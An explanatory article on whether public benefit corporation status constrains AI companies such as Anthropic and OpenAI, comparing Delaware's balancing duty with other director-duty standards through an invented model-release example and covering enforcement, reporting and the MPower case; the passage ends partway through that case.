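# Public benefit corporations and AI companies: does a duty to consider a mission constrain them?

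## What is a public benefit corporation, and why do AI companies use the form?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a type of for-profit company under the law of Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated. The company names a purpose other than profit in its founding document. Its directors must balance that purpose, the financial interests of stockholders, and the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct. In most other respects, a PBC is an ordinary business. It sells shares, pays taxes, and can pay dividends. Most other US states offer a similar form, generally called a benefit corporation.

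Two leading AI developers are PBCs, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, in the largest stock offering on record, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Anthropic is the most valuable PBC, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

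### Directors and their duties

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its owners, that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The owners, called stockholders, normally elect a board of directors, which makes the biggest decisions and appoints the chief executive. Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and who may vote on what.

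Because directors control other people's money, the law places fiduciary duties on them. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for their own gain. A stockholder who thinks the directors have broken a duty can sue. In Delaware, such cases go to the Court of Chancery, a specialist court without juries.

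Delaware judges are reluctant to make business decisions for companies, so they apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, they presume that the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in the matter and acted in good faith. Unless a stockholder produces facts that defeat this presumption, the judge upholds the decision as long as it had some rational business purpose, without asking whether it was wise. If the stockholder defeats the presumption, the directors have to justify the decision on its merits, which is much harder. Delaware also has an intermediate test for when directors may be tempted to protect their own positions, most often when they are fending off a takeover.

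### eBay v. Newmark

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation should act for the good of its stockholders. The standard illustration is a dispute over craigslist, the classified-advertising website.

eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004. The other two stockholders, the founder Craig Newmark and the chief executive James Buckmaster, held the majority and dominated the board. They ran the site largely as a community service. Nearly all listings were free, the site carried no third-party advertising, and its income came from fees for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. In June 2007 eBay launched a competing American site, as its agreement with craigslist allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake, eBay refused, and on 1 January 2008 the two directors retaliated. They adopted a "rights plan", better known as a poison pill, which blocked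 eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones hard to sell. They offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist first refusal over their old ones; both of them accepted, eBay declined, and its holding shrank to 24.9%. They also changed the board elections so that eBay could no longer put a director on the board by itself.

In court they defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture, which they feared eBay would dismantle after they died and their heirs sold out. The chief judge of the Court of Chancery, Chandler (2010), did not accept this defense in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. He cancelled the pill and the share offer and upheld only the new election rules. He reasoned that because the two men had chosen a for-profit form and taken millions of dollars from an outside investor, they had a duty to promote the company's value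 for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." If they had been the only owners, nobody would have been in a position to object.

*The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) records that many commentators take the decision as firm proof that stockholder wealth is the only aim the law permits a for-profit corporation. The case is somewhat weaker proof than that, because Chandler also found as a fact that the talk of culture was a cover and that the directors had acted to punish eBay for competing. The directors would probably have lost under a more lenient doctrine too.

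Chandler was equally clear that directors keep some discretion. Where the business judgment rule applies, the court will not question a rational view of how charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular company culture ultimately serve stockholders. The rule did not protect the poison pill because the pill was a takeover defence. Under the intermediate test, the directors had to show that they reasonably perceived a threat and responded proportionately. Chandler did not disturb the free listings, and even suggested that they had a commercial purpose, since they attract the users who make New York brokers willing to pay for listings.

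An ordinary board can therefore delay a product, fund safety research or turn away a customer, as long as it can give some rational explanation of how the decision benefits stockholders. An AI company's board could usually give one, since a serious accident would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost business. A board runs into legal trouble if it says openly that it is giving up stockholders' money for someone else's benefit.

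An ordinary corporation also has much less freedom than a public benefit corporation when a buyer appears. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors out of that position.

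### How the form arose

B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006, began certifying companies with good social and environmental records as "B Corps", but the directors of a certified company could still owe their legal duties to stockholders alone. So B Lab promoted a model statute for states to adopt, and in 2010 Maryland became the first state to pass a benefit corporation law.

Delaware was the nineteenth state to authorize this kind of corporation, and its provisions took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, an open legal casebook. Its law mattered more than the previous eighteen because, according to Sustainable Brands' *New Leaf Paper Joins 17 Firms Registering as Benefit Corps in Delaware*, most venture-backed businesses and nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 were incorporated there. The early adopters were in businesses far from AI, and included Method,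 which makes soap, and Plum, which makes baby food.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a company's charter must identify it as a PBC in the heading and name at least one specific public benefit. That benefit can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The rest of the charter looks much like an ordinary company's, according to Practical Law's guide for lawyers, *Certificate of Incorporation (DE)* (2020). *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains that the board's decisions ultimately aim at stockholder value in an ordinary corporation, but at a balance among three sets of interests in a PBC.

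A benefit corporation is a kind of company that state law recognises, while a B Corp is a company of any kind that has met B Lab's standards for social and environmental performance. People often confuse the two. B Lab has recently rewritten its standards, and the first nine companies passed the new version in June 2026, according to BusinessGreen's *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026). B Lab helped the PBC form to spread by telling Delaware corporations to adopt it or another benefit form if they wanted to keep using its mark, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Capital Markets Embrace a Novel Corporate Form*. Delaware does not require a PBC to be certified or to have its conduct examined before it takes the name, though a PBC may write outside certification into its charter.

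The number of benefit corporations is hard to establish. Researchers at New York University searched state records for the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) and could verify figures in only 13 jurisdictions, although 41 or 42 states (the Center gives both numbers) and the District of Columbia have the form. They found close to 7,000 companies, including 3,057 in Colorado and 2,170 in New York. That total overcounts Colorado, where only about 1,000 of the companies were in good standing in April 2026. It also omits Delaware, which the researchers expect to be one of the main hubs, because the state's registry offers no practical way to count PBCs.

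Far fewer PBCs are publicly traded. Morrison Foerster counted only one that went public between 2013 and 2019. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) counts nineteen that had ever traded, excluding shell companies set up to merge with private firms. So when Anthropic listed, investors and judges had few earlier examples to learn from, and nearly all were much smaller companies.

### The AI companies and their stated purposes

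Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding in 2021. Its first charter committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to the copy that Willison (2026) quotes. The company later changed the ending to "for the long-term benefit of humanity", the wording in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

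OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and moved its business into a PBC, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025. The Grunin Center reports that the company and the nonprofit foundation that controls it have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

Other AI developers have used the form but drawn less attention for it. Inflection AI, which built the chatbot Pi, is a PBC, and so is Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024. Nevada's law follows B Lab's model more closely than Delaware's does, and gives every benefit corporation the general purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment.

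These purposes are very broad. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) advises a PBC to define its benefit narrowly, although the statute does not say how specific the definition must be. A company that promises to plant trees can measure its progress by counting them. But "the long-term benefit of humanity" is compatible with both releasing a powerful model early, so that people gain from it sooner, and holding it back.

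The wording of a PBC's purpose does not by itself separate it from its rivals either. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Anthropic's clause with Google DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and finds the same promise in both. But DeepMind's sentence comes from its website, and DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Lévesque also quotes "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which comes from the OpenAI Charter. Despite its name, the Charter is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. Ortutay draws a similar contrast with Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in the company's 2004 prospectus but bound nobody. The directors of a PBC do at least have a legal duty to weigh the purpose stated in its certificate.

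### Why they chose it

OpenAI changed its structure mainly to raise money. When it announced the change in December 2024, it argued that it needed far more capital than its existing structure could attract. That structure capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the Grunin Center explains that such a cap risked driving away people who wanted a large upside. The need for capital explains why OpenAI left its old structure, but not why it chose a PBC over an ordinary corporation, which would also have removed the cap. The PBC also offered a way to keep the mission in the charter while taking conventional investment.

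The form does not seem to deter investors. Using data on all Delaware PBCs, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) found in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* that PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Investors' preferences explain part of the gap, since funding for PBCs rises when venture firms raise funds with a social aim and falls after states pass laws against such investing. A start-up would not necessarily double its chances by changing its charter, because founders who choose the form may differ from other founders in ways that also attract investors.

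Anthropic has put more weight on legal protection. In its registration statement, it calls the form "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", and it argued in 2023 that PBC status lets its directors weigh the wider effects of a decision, such as whether to release a particular model, alongside stockholders' interests. How much latitude this adds is debatable, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board's everyday decisions if the board can plausibly link them to long-term value. PBC status matters when the board can't make that link, for instance if a company permanently shelved a profitable model because the danger fell entirely on outsiders, or turned down a high offer from a buyer it thought reckless.

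Cover of this kind protects directors who already want to make the costly choice, but it does not by itself make reluctant directors choose it. Both companies have added other controls. OpenAI's foundation appoints its directors, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of Anthropic's. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The question then is whether a duty to consider the mission will lead an AI company's directors to decide anything differently from the directors of an ordinary company.

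## Must directors consider the mission, balance it or put it first?

A duty's effect on directors' decisions depends first on its wording. Some laws only allow directors to consider people other than stockholders. Others require it, and the strictest require directors to put a stated purpose ahead of making money. Applying each law to the same decision shows where they differ.

Suppose an AI company has finished a model and could delay its release for more safety work. In this example, with invented figures, the delay would cost the company $4 billion in profit and cut the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm to outsiders from 2% to 1%. Suppose too that the company would never have to pay for the accident, and that the delay has no other effect on anyone. One percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion, so the delay would leave outsiders $10 billion better off on average and stockholders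 $4 billion worse off. None of the laws below requires directors to do this arithmetic, but the example lets us apply each law to the same facts.

### Laws under which directors may consider others

The board of an ordinary Delaware corporation can release the model without breaking any duty to its stockholders, who gain from the release. It can also delay if it can explain how waiting helps stockholders, for example by protecting the company's reputation.

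Courts accept thin explanations for boards' decisions. *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (Joo, 2025) recounts a 1991 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court let Occidental Petroleum build a $50 million museum for its chief executive's private art collection and pledge another $35 million to run it. The court was satisfied by the company's annual reports, which said that supporting the collection brought it goodwill. A board still runs a legal risk if it openly puts other people ahead of stockholders. According to *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026), Delaware courts also step in on the rare occasions when that is the only possible explanation for a board's actions.

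The example assumes that the company pays nothing for the accident, and this matters a good deal. If it would wipe out the company, reducing the accident's probability by one percentage point is worth 1% of the company's value to stockholders. For a company worth more than $400 billion, that is more than the $4 billion of lost profit, so a board that cared only about stockholders would delay. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, the reduction would be worth $15 billion. A duty to a mission therefore matters most when the harm falls on people who can't make the company pay for it.

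Most states, though not Delaware, also have constituency statutes. Joo quotes Pennsylvania's, which lets a board consider how its decisions affect "any or all groups", including employees, suppliers, customers, creditors and the communities where the company has offices. These statutes generally apply automatically to every corporation in the state. A board in one of these states could give the danger to outsiders as a reason for delay, although it is less settled how much of the stockholders' money it could give up for them. It could also ignore the danger and go ahead with the release. Alexander (2016), in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, considers this a weakness because directors can bring up other people's interests when these match management's own and leave them out the rest of the time.

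### Laws under which directors must consider others

Section 172 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to do what he or she believes in good faith will best promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", meaning its shareholders. In doing so, the director must "have regard" to other matters, including the long-term consequences of the decision, the interests of employees, and the impact on "the community and the environment".

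The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* describe this approach as "enlightened shareholder value". According to the notes, paying lip service to the list is not enough, and directors will often need to take some action to comply. But a director who acts in good faith is not liable for missing a step that would not have changed the decision.

In the example, British directors would have to look into the trillion-dollar risk before deciding, but they would still have to do what they believe is best for shareholders. They should wait if they believe that waiting will protect the company's reputation and that this is worth more than $4 billion. If they believe that waiting would lose the $4 billion with no such benefit, they have to release. So section 172 may leave less room for delay than an American constituency statute does, even though its "must have regard to" sounds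 stronger than the American "may consider".

The model benefit corporation legislation, which B Lab promoted to the states, removes that final test. The District of Columbia adopted the model's rule for directors. Under the D.C. Council's *Standard of conduct for directors*, they "shall consider the effects of any action upon" seven things: the shareholders, the workforce, customers, the community, the environment, the company's short-term and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public benefit purposes. Several of these cover more than one group, and Murray (2014) counts thirteen in *Social Enterprise Innovation* by separating them.

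Under the same rule, directors facing a conflict between these interests "need not give priority" to any person or group over another, unless the company has stated in its articles (the equivalent of Delaware's charter) that it intends to give priority to certain interests connected with its public benefit purpose. Without such a statement, directors must consider everyone on the list and can then favour whomever they like.

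A board under this rule would have to discuss the risk to outsiders. It could then release the model, or delay and openly give the outsiders' safety as its reason. Clark and Babson (2012), in *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations*, regard the compulsory element as the main advance on constituency statutes. Clark drafted the early benefit corporation laws. Maryland's, the first, covers a "decision not to act" as well as an action, so a board there would have to consider the effects of holding a model back as well as those of releasing it. The law also provides that creating a public benefit is in the company's best interests, which Clark and Babson say guards against a presumption that money comes first.

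Joo thinks all this adds very little. The model legislation requires directors to consider other people but not to do anything for them, and in Joo's view ordinary corporations were already free to act responsibly. Clark and Babson disagree about ordinary corporations, because some responsible choices never pay for themselves, such as always turning down cheaper suppliers in favour of sustainable ones. They think the directors of a company that did this could not be sure of winning if a stockholder sued, and that this uncertainty discourages them from pursuing the mission.

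Both points can be right. A board that wants to delay a release benefits from being able to give its true reason. The outsiders benefit less, because a board that wants to release only has to consider them first.

Some states have changed the rule on priority:

- Minnesota's is stricter. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Standard of Conduct for Directors*, directors of a general benefit corporation "may not give regular, presumptive, or permanent priority" to shareholders' financial interests. They could still choose profit in a single case, such as this release, but they could not make it a standing policy.
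- Maine's is looser. The Maine Legislature (2019) provided that directors "may give priority to an interest or factor" according to the company's articles, which reads more like a permission than a command.
- New York's gives the general public benefit priority over other corporate purposes, according to Murray, who adds that the concept is vague and probably includes benefits to shareholders.

### Delaware's duty to balance

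Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their PBCs, uses the verb "balances" instead. Under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code, the board must manage or direct a PBC's business and affairs in a way that balances three things: the stockholders' "pecuniary" (financial) interests, the interests of everyone "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and whatever specific benefit the company's charter names. Section 362(a) repeats the requirement and adds that a PBC is intended "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". The balancing words have not changed since the original law of 2013, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*. Neither section ranks the three interests or has a counterpart to the model legislation's clause on priority.

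When Murray interviewed two of the lawyers who drafted the Delaware law in 2013, they disagreed on whether "balance" would require more of directors than "consider". Samuel Nolen thought it would. Frederick Alexander, who later wrote the guidebook, thought people had exaggerated the difference, because a board can balance several interests and still give one of them almost no weight. Bill Callison, a lawyer involved in Colorado's version of the law, told Murray that "consider" was the more active word and that "balance" was vague and less vulnerable to attack.

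Murray thinks directors who must "consider" an interest can think about it and then disregard it completely, while directors who must "balance" it probably have to give it some weight, though not equal weight. That fits the ordinary meaning of the words, because someone who gives an interest no weight has not balanced it against anything. By 2016 Alexander accepted that this reading was "likely correct", but he still doubted that it would make much practical difference, because Delaware protects informed and disinterested directors from having a court redo their balancing.

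In the example, a board could give outsiders "some weight" and still choose to release. Suppose the directors count each dollar of harm to outsiders as *w* dollars of profit. Delay is the better choice when 10 × *w* is greater than 4, that is, when *w* is greater than 0.4. A board that counts outsiders' dollars equally with stockholders' (*w* = 1) will delay. A board that counts them at 30 cents each will release, since $10 billion of harm then counts as only $3 billion, against $4 billion of profit. A duty to balance would require delay only if the law set a minimum *w* above 0.4, and Delaware's law sets no minimum.

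The stronger reading matters more in extreme cases. If the delay cut the chance of the accident by fifty percentage points, it would prevent $500 billion of harm on average. The board could justify release only by counting a dollar of harm to outsiders as less than a cent of profit. It would then be hard to argue that the board had balanced the interests at all. If the board only had to consider those interests, it could acknowledge the danger and release anyway.

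Alexander claims more for the duty elsewhere in the guidebook. He writes that the law raises the interests of other people "to a level of importance equal to that of stockholders", and suggests that directors aim to earn a competitive return while having a net positive effect both on society and on the benefit in the charter. This is sensible advice for a board that wants to benefit everyone, but the statute does not require it. Section 365(a) does not make the interests equal, and a company could do some net harm to society in a given year without clearly breaking the law.

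The wording also leaves open whether directors must balance interests in each decision or only in their conduct as a whole. Section 365(a) applies to how they manage "the business and affairs" of the company, which could mean its conduct over several years. A board might release one AI model for profit, hold back the next for safety, and argue that its overall record was balanced. However, section 365(b) refers to "a decision implicating the balance requirement", which suggests that a single decision can also be tested. The model legislation is clearer because it requires directors to consider the effects of "any action".

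The balancing duty also benefits stockholders, whose financial interests are among the three the board must balance. If the delay cost $4 billion and prevented only $1 million of expected harm, stockholders could reasonably complain. A PBC's board may put its mission first in a particular decision, but a permanent policy of giving profit no weight would be hard to reconcile with section 365(a).

### Duties to put the purpose first

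A charity's directors have a stronger duty, because a charity has no owners with a claim to its profits. British law puts this duty in the same section as the duty to shareholders. Where a company has purposes other than its members' benefit, section 172(2) replaces that benefit with "achieving those purposes". The explanatory notes give charitable companies as an example. The directors of such a company must do what they believe in good faith is most likely to achieve its purpose. American nonprofit law is broadly similar. A nonprofit corporation may make a profit, but its directors must use the money for its charitable purpose.

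Suppose a charity owned the model in the example, and its purpose was to protect the public from dangerous AI. The $4 billion would not count as a benefit in itself, so the charity would ordinarily have to delay the release. The directors could release the model only if they honestly believed they could use the $4 billion to prevent more than $10 billion of harm, such as by paying for safety research. A charity that funds very effective work might believe that, so money can matter even when directors must put the mission first. OpenAI's restructuring agreements are stricter about safety decisions, requiring directors to consider only the mission.

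A company can also exist partly to benefit its members and partly for other purposes. According to the British notes, its directors then decide in good faith how far the other purposes replace the members' benefit. That leaves them with much the same freedom as the directors of a PBC.

The table sets out the results for the invented example, in which delay costs stockholders $4 billion and spares outsiders an expected $10 billion.

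| Legal standard | Operative words | Can the board delay? | Can the board release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Duty to stockholders, from case law | Yes, if it can link the delay to stockholder value | Yes |
| Constituency statute | May consider | Yes, though how much it can give up is unsettled | Yes |
| UK section 172 | Must "have regard" | Only if it believes that delay is best for shareholders | Yes, and it must if it believes that release is best for shareholders |
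| Model legislation | "Shall consider", "need not give priority" | Yes | Yes, after considering the harm |
| Model legislation, with articles that put public safety first | Same words, with the exception in force | Yes, and it must | No |
| Minnesota general benefit corporation | No "regular, presumptive, or permanent priority" for profit | Yes | Yes, but not under a standing policy of putting profit first |
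| Delaware PBC | "Balances" | Yes | Yes, if it gives outsiders some weight |
| Charity with a public-safety purpose | Must pursue the purpose | Yes, and it ordinarily must | Only if it believes that the profit would do more for the purpose |

Only two of these standards require delay, and both do so only if the purpose clearly covers the harm in question. A duty to put the purpose first therefore constrains directors less when the purpose is vague or narrow.

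### How specific must the purpose be?

The model legislation gives every benefit corporation the same broad purpose, called a general public benefit, which means a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole. A company may add specific purposes. Delaware's section 362(a)(1) instead requires a PBC's charter to identify "one or more specific public benefits to be promoted by the corporation". Delaware keeps a broad obligation through the directors' duty to balance the interests of everyone whom the company materially affects.

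Alexander suggests that the drafters may have wanted a specific benefit because the interests of everyone affected are too broad to hold directors to. A board can nearly always find somebody who gained from its decision. Directors have more difficulty avoiding a benefit that the charter names. He too advises companies to choose a narrow purpose, but one wide enough to last as the business changes. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren could name nutritious meals for them as its purpose without specifying how it provides them.

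Delaware has not enforced this distinction strictly. Murray reports that one lawyer took the model legislation's definition of general public benefit, put it in a PBC's charter as the "specific" benefit, and left the details to the company's bylaws. The Delaware Secretary of State accepted such filings at the time.

It is easier to check whether a company has followed its stated purposes when they are specific. Joo examined the purposes in the articles of Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company that is a California benefit corporation. One is to give 1% of its annual net revenue to environmental groups, which anyone with the accounts can check. Another is to provide a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment". In June 2024 the company gave ninety customer-service workers three days to choose between moving to one of seven cities and leaving with severance pay. Joo thinks the second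 purpose is so vague that nobody could prove the company had violated it. Patagonia adopted the 1% pledge in 1985, decades before the legal form existed.

The purposes of OpenAI and Anthropic, which refer to the benefit of humanity, are much closer to the vague kind. Suppose that, in the release example, scientists would use the new model to develop medicines, and that the delay would cost patients $12 billion in lost benefits (another invented figure). Waiting would then cost outsiders more than the $10 billion it would save them. A board that put humanity first would therefore have to release the model, and so would a board that cared only about profit.

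The directors could also reach that result by changing an estimate. If they thought the extra safety work would reduce the chance of the accident by 0.3 percentage points instead of one, it would prevent $3 billion of harm on average. That is less than the lost profit, even if they counted a dollar lost by outsiders the same as a dollar lost by shareholders. Or they might argue that a less careful rival would release a similar model during the delay, so waiting would prevent very little harm. Such estimates are hard to check because there is no long record of trillion-dollar AI accidents. Two honest boards with the same charter could therefore reach opposite decisions, and a board that only wanted the profit could give the same reasons as an honest board that chose to release the model.

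A narrower purpose would rule out some of these arguments. If a charity existed solely to reduce the risk of catastrophic AI accidents, its directors could not justify a release by pointing to the medicines. In a PBC with the same purpose, the patients would still count as people the company materially affects, but the board could no longer cite them as part of the specific benefit. Murray suggests that a court might put the specific purpose ahead of the general requirement if they conflicted, following the usual rule for interpreting statutes. Murray would have preferred the law to explicitly make the specific purpose a PBC's top priority.

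B Lab opposed laws that let a company adopt only a narrow purpose, because the company could serve that purpose while doing harm in other ways. Its co-founder Jay Coen Gilbert, quoted by Murray, gave the example of a business that sells fair-trade coffee while polluting or treating its workers badly. Callison disagreed, arguing that a compulsory general purpose puts a "mighty load" on a company with a defined mission, since it has to consider numerous groups in every decision. An AI company whose only purpose was to prevent catastrophes would have a problem similar to the coffee seller's. Its directors might decide never to release a powerful model, however many patients it could help. Delaware's duty to balance would require them to consider those patients and the stockholders as well, but would again let them decide how much weight to give each.

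## Who can enforce the duty, and what would a court ask?

Delaware lets a PBC's directors decide how much weight to give each interest, so a board that cares only about profit faces little legal risk unless somebody can sue and win. Under sections 365 to 367 of the Delaware Code, only stockholders can sue, and directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake will usually win. The Court of Chancery first explained PBC directors' duties in July 2026, when it ruled on the rescue of a student-loan company.

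### Directors owe no duty to the public

Section 365(b) rules out lawsuits by the people the company is meant to benefit. Directors must balance those people's interests, but they do not owe "any duty to any person" merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. For example, a person cannot sue Anthropic's directors simply as a member of the humanity it is meant to benefit. A person injured by an AI system can still sue the company under ordinary negligence or product liability law, because the section limits only duties that arise from PBC status.

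The model legislation also denies beneficiaries a right to sue. Without such a rule, a board could be sued whichever way it decided. In the example of the delayed AI model, people at risk from an accident could sue over a release, and patients waiting for new medicines could sue over a delay. The drawback is that the people with the most to lose depend on others to act for them. At most PBCs only the stockholders can do so, but at OpenAI the attorneys general of California and Delaware also have powers under the restructuring agreements.

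### The safe harbour

The rest of section 365(b) is a safe harbour for directors' balancing decisions. A court must treat directors as having met their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that one sensible person could approve the decision, even if most would have decided differently.

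*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, by two Delaware lawyers, Greco and Guarnera (2026), describes this as a business judgment rule in statutory form. Unlike an ordinary board, a PBC's board can justify its decision by any of the three interests.

Section 365(c) also protects directors who own the company's stock. Their ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. This matters at AI companies, where a founder's shares can be worth billions. Suppose an early release would raise the value of one director's shares by $1 billion. That director has a reason to vote for it, but the law would normally count the vote as disinterested because every other stockholder gains in proportion. A director who secretly owned the company's main chip supplier would not get the same treatment, because the other stockholders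 would not share the supplier's gains.

The same section makes it unlikely that directors will have to pay damages for neglecting the mission. Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The original 2013 law let companies adopt this protection in their charters, and since 2020 every PBC has had it by default.

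A stockholder could still ask the court to block a decision or declare it unlawful, but would first need to know what the board had done.

### What the company must report

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives.

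The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and then the company assesses itself. An AI company could count the safety papers it publishes and leave out the accidents its models cause. A company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Section 366 sets no penalty for a company that fails to send the statement.

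The model legislation has stricter reporting requirements. A company must publish a report on its website every year and assess its overall performance against a standard developed by an independent organisation. No audit is required, and many benefit corporations have ignored the reporting duty altogether. Still, a journalist or a customer can read a report on a website, whereas a private PBC in Delaware can share its statement only with its investors. The difference shrinks once a company is listed, because anyone can become a stockholder by buying a share.

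### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. The older wording, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), allowed holders of that much stock to bring a derivative suit, so a smaller stockholder could have argued that other kinds of suit remained open. The present wording, adopted in 2020, also applies the threshold to "any other type of action".

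For a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is less than 2% of the company's value, so it sets the minimum stake, which does not rise as the company grows. For an AI company worth $1 trillion, listing therefore cuts the minimum from $20 billion to $2 million.

| Company | Value | 2% of the shares | Minimum holding to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI company | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
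| Listed AI company | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic in May 2026, before listing | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at the close on 19 November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $2 million |

The May figure is the valuation investors gave Anthropic in a private funding round. The November figure comes from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which gives a closing price of $97.17 a share. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) values the company at $1.3 trillion at the same close. The minimum is $2 million on either figure, or 20,583 shares at $97.17 each.

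Very few investors could have met the test before the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought about $26.0 billion of its stock in a private sale alongside the public offering. Together they bought less than 2% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Now that the company is listed, a pension fund could easily qualify, and a thousand people with 21 shares each could qualify together.

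OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did, and a private company's stockholders need the full 2% to sue. Under section 367, going public allows many more people to sue on behalf of a company's mission, although people usually think it also puts the mission under pressure because new investors want profits.

A stockholder who brings a derivative suit must also meet the usual conditions. The stockholder must have owned stock when the board made the decision, so a campaigner can't buy stock afterwards to challenge it. The stockholder must also either ask the board to bring the suit or show that at least half of the directors could not judge such a request impartially. A stockholder can sometimes do this by showing that the directors would probably have to pay damages if the suit succeeded. Section 365(c) removes most of that risk when directors have only failed to balance the competing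 interests, so this argument will often be unavailable.

The model legislation has a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. Holders of 2% of a class of shares can bring one, and there is no $2 million alternative. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would again mean about $20 billion of stock. But any director can also bring one, as can anyone the company names in its articles, such as a safety charity. In Delaware, by contrast, a director who thinks colleagues are ignoring the mission needs as much stock as any other plaintiff. The model legislation does not let the plaintiff collect damages for a failure to create public benefit, so its proceeding, too, is mainly a way to get a court order.

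### The rescue of MPower

MPower Financing is a PBC whose mission is to help international students attend universities in the United States, and it has lent them more than $600 million. The account of its rescue below comes from a complaint that some of its stockholders filed. Nathan Cook, a judge of the Court of Chancery, had to accept the stockholders' factual claims as true when he decided whether the case could go ahead (Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*).

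In October 2024 MPower hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed. The company urgently needed money because its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025.

Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. On 20 January the firms offered MPower $15 million. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but asked for the right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, which later became $2.25. MPower's previous funding round, in July 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50 a share. Converting the debt at the lower price would create so many new shares that the two firms would own about 85% of the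 company, and the other stockholders' stake would shrink from 74.5% to 15%.

The board approved the terms the next day but stayed free to look for better ones. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board handed the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. A lawyer for the company recommended a stockholder vote, and the chief executive agreed, but one of Tilden Park's directors objected.

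The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for the same amount of money with less dilution. Other investors had nine days in March to review MPower's documents and make an offer. The adviser turned away a group of existing stockholders who proposed to raise $20 million. Two groups that together owned more than half of the stock then wrote to the board to oppose the deal and ask for a stockholder vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without one. Under the final agreements, the two firms would lend about $28.1 million and could appoint seven directors. MPower would also need the firms' consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, or hire and fire managers.

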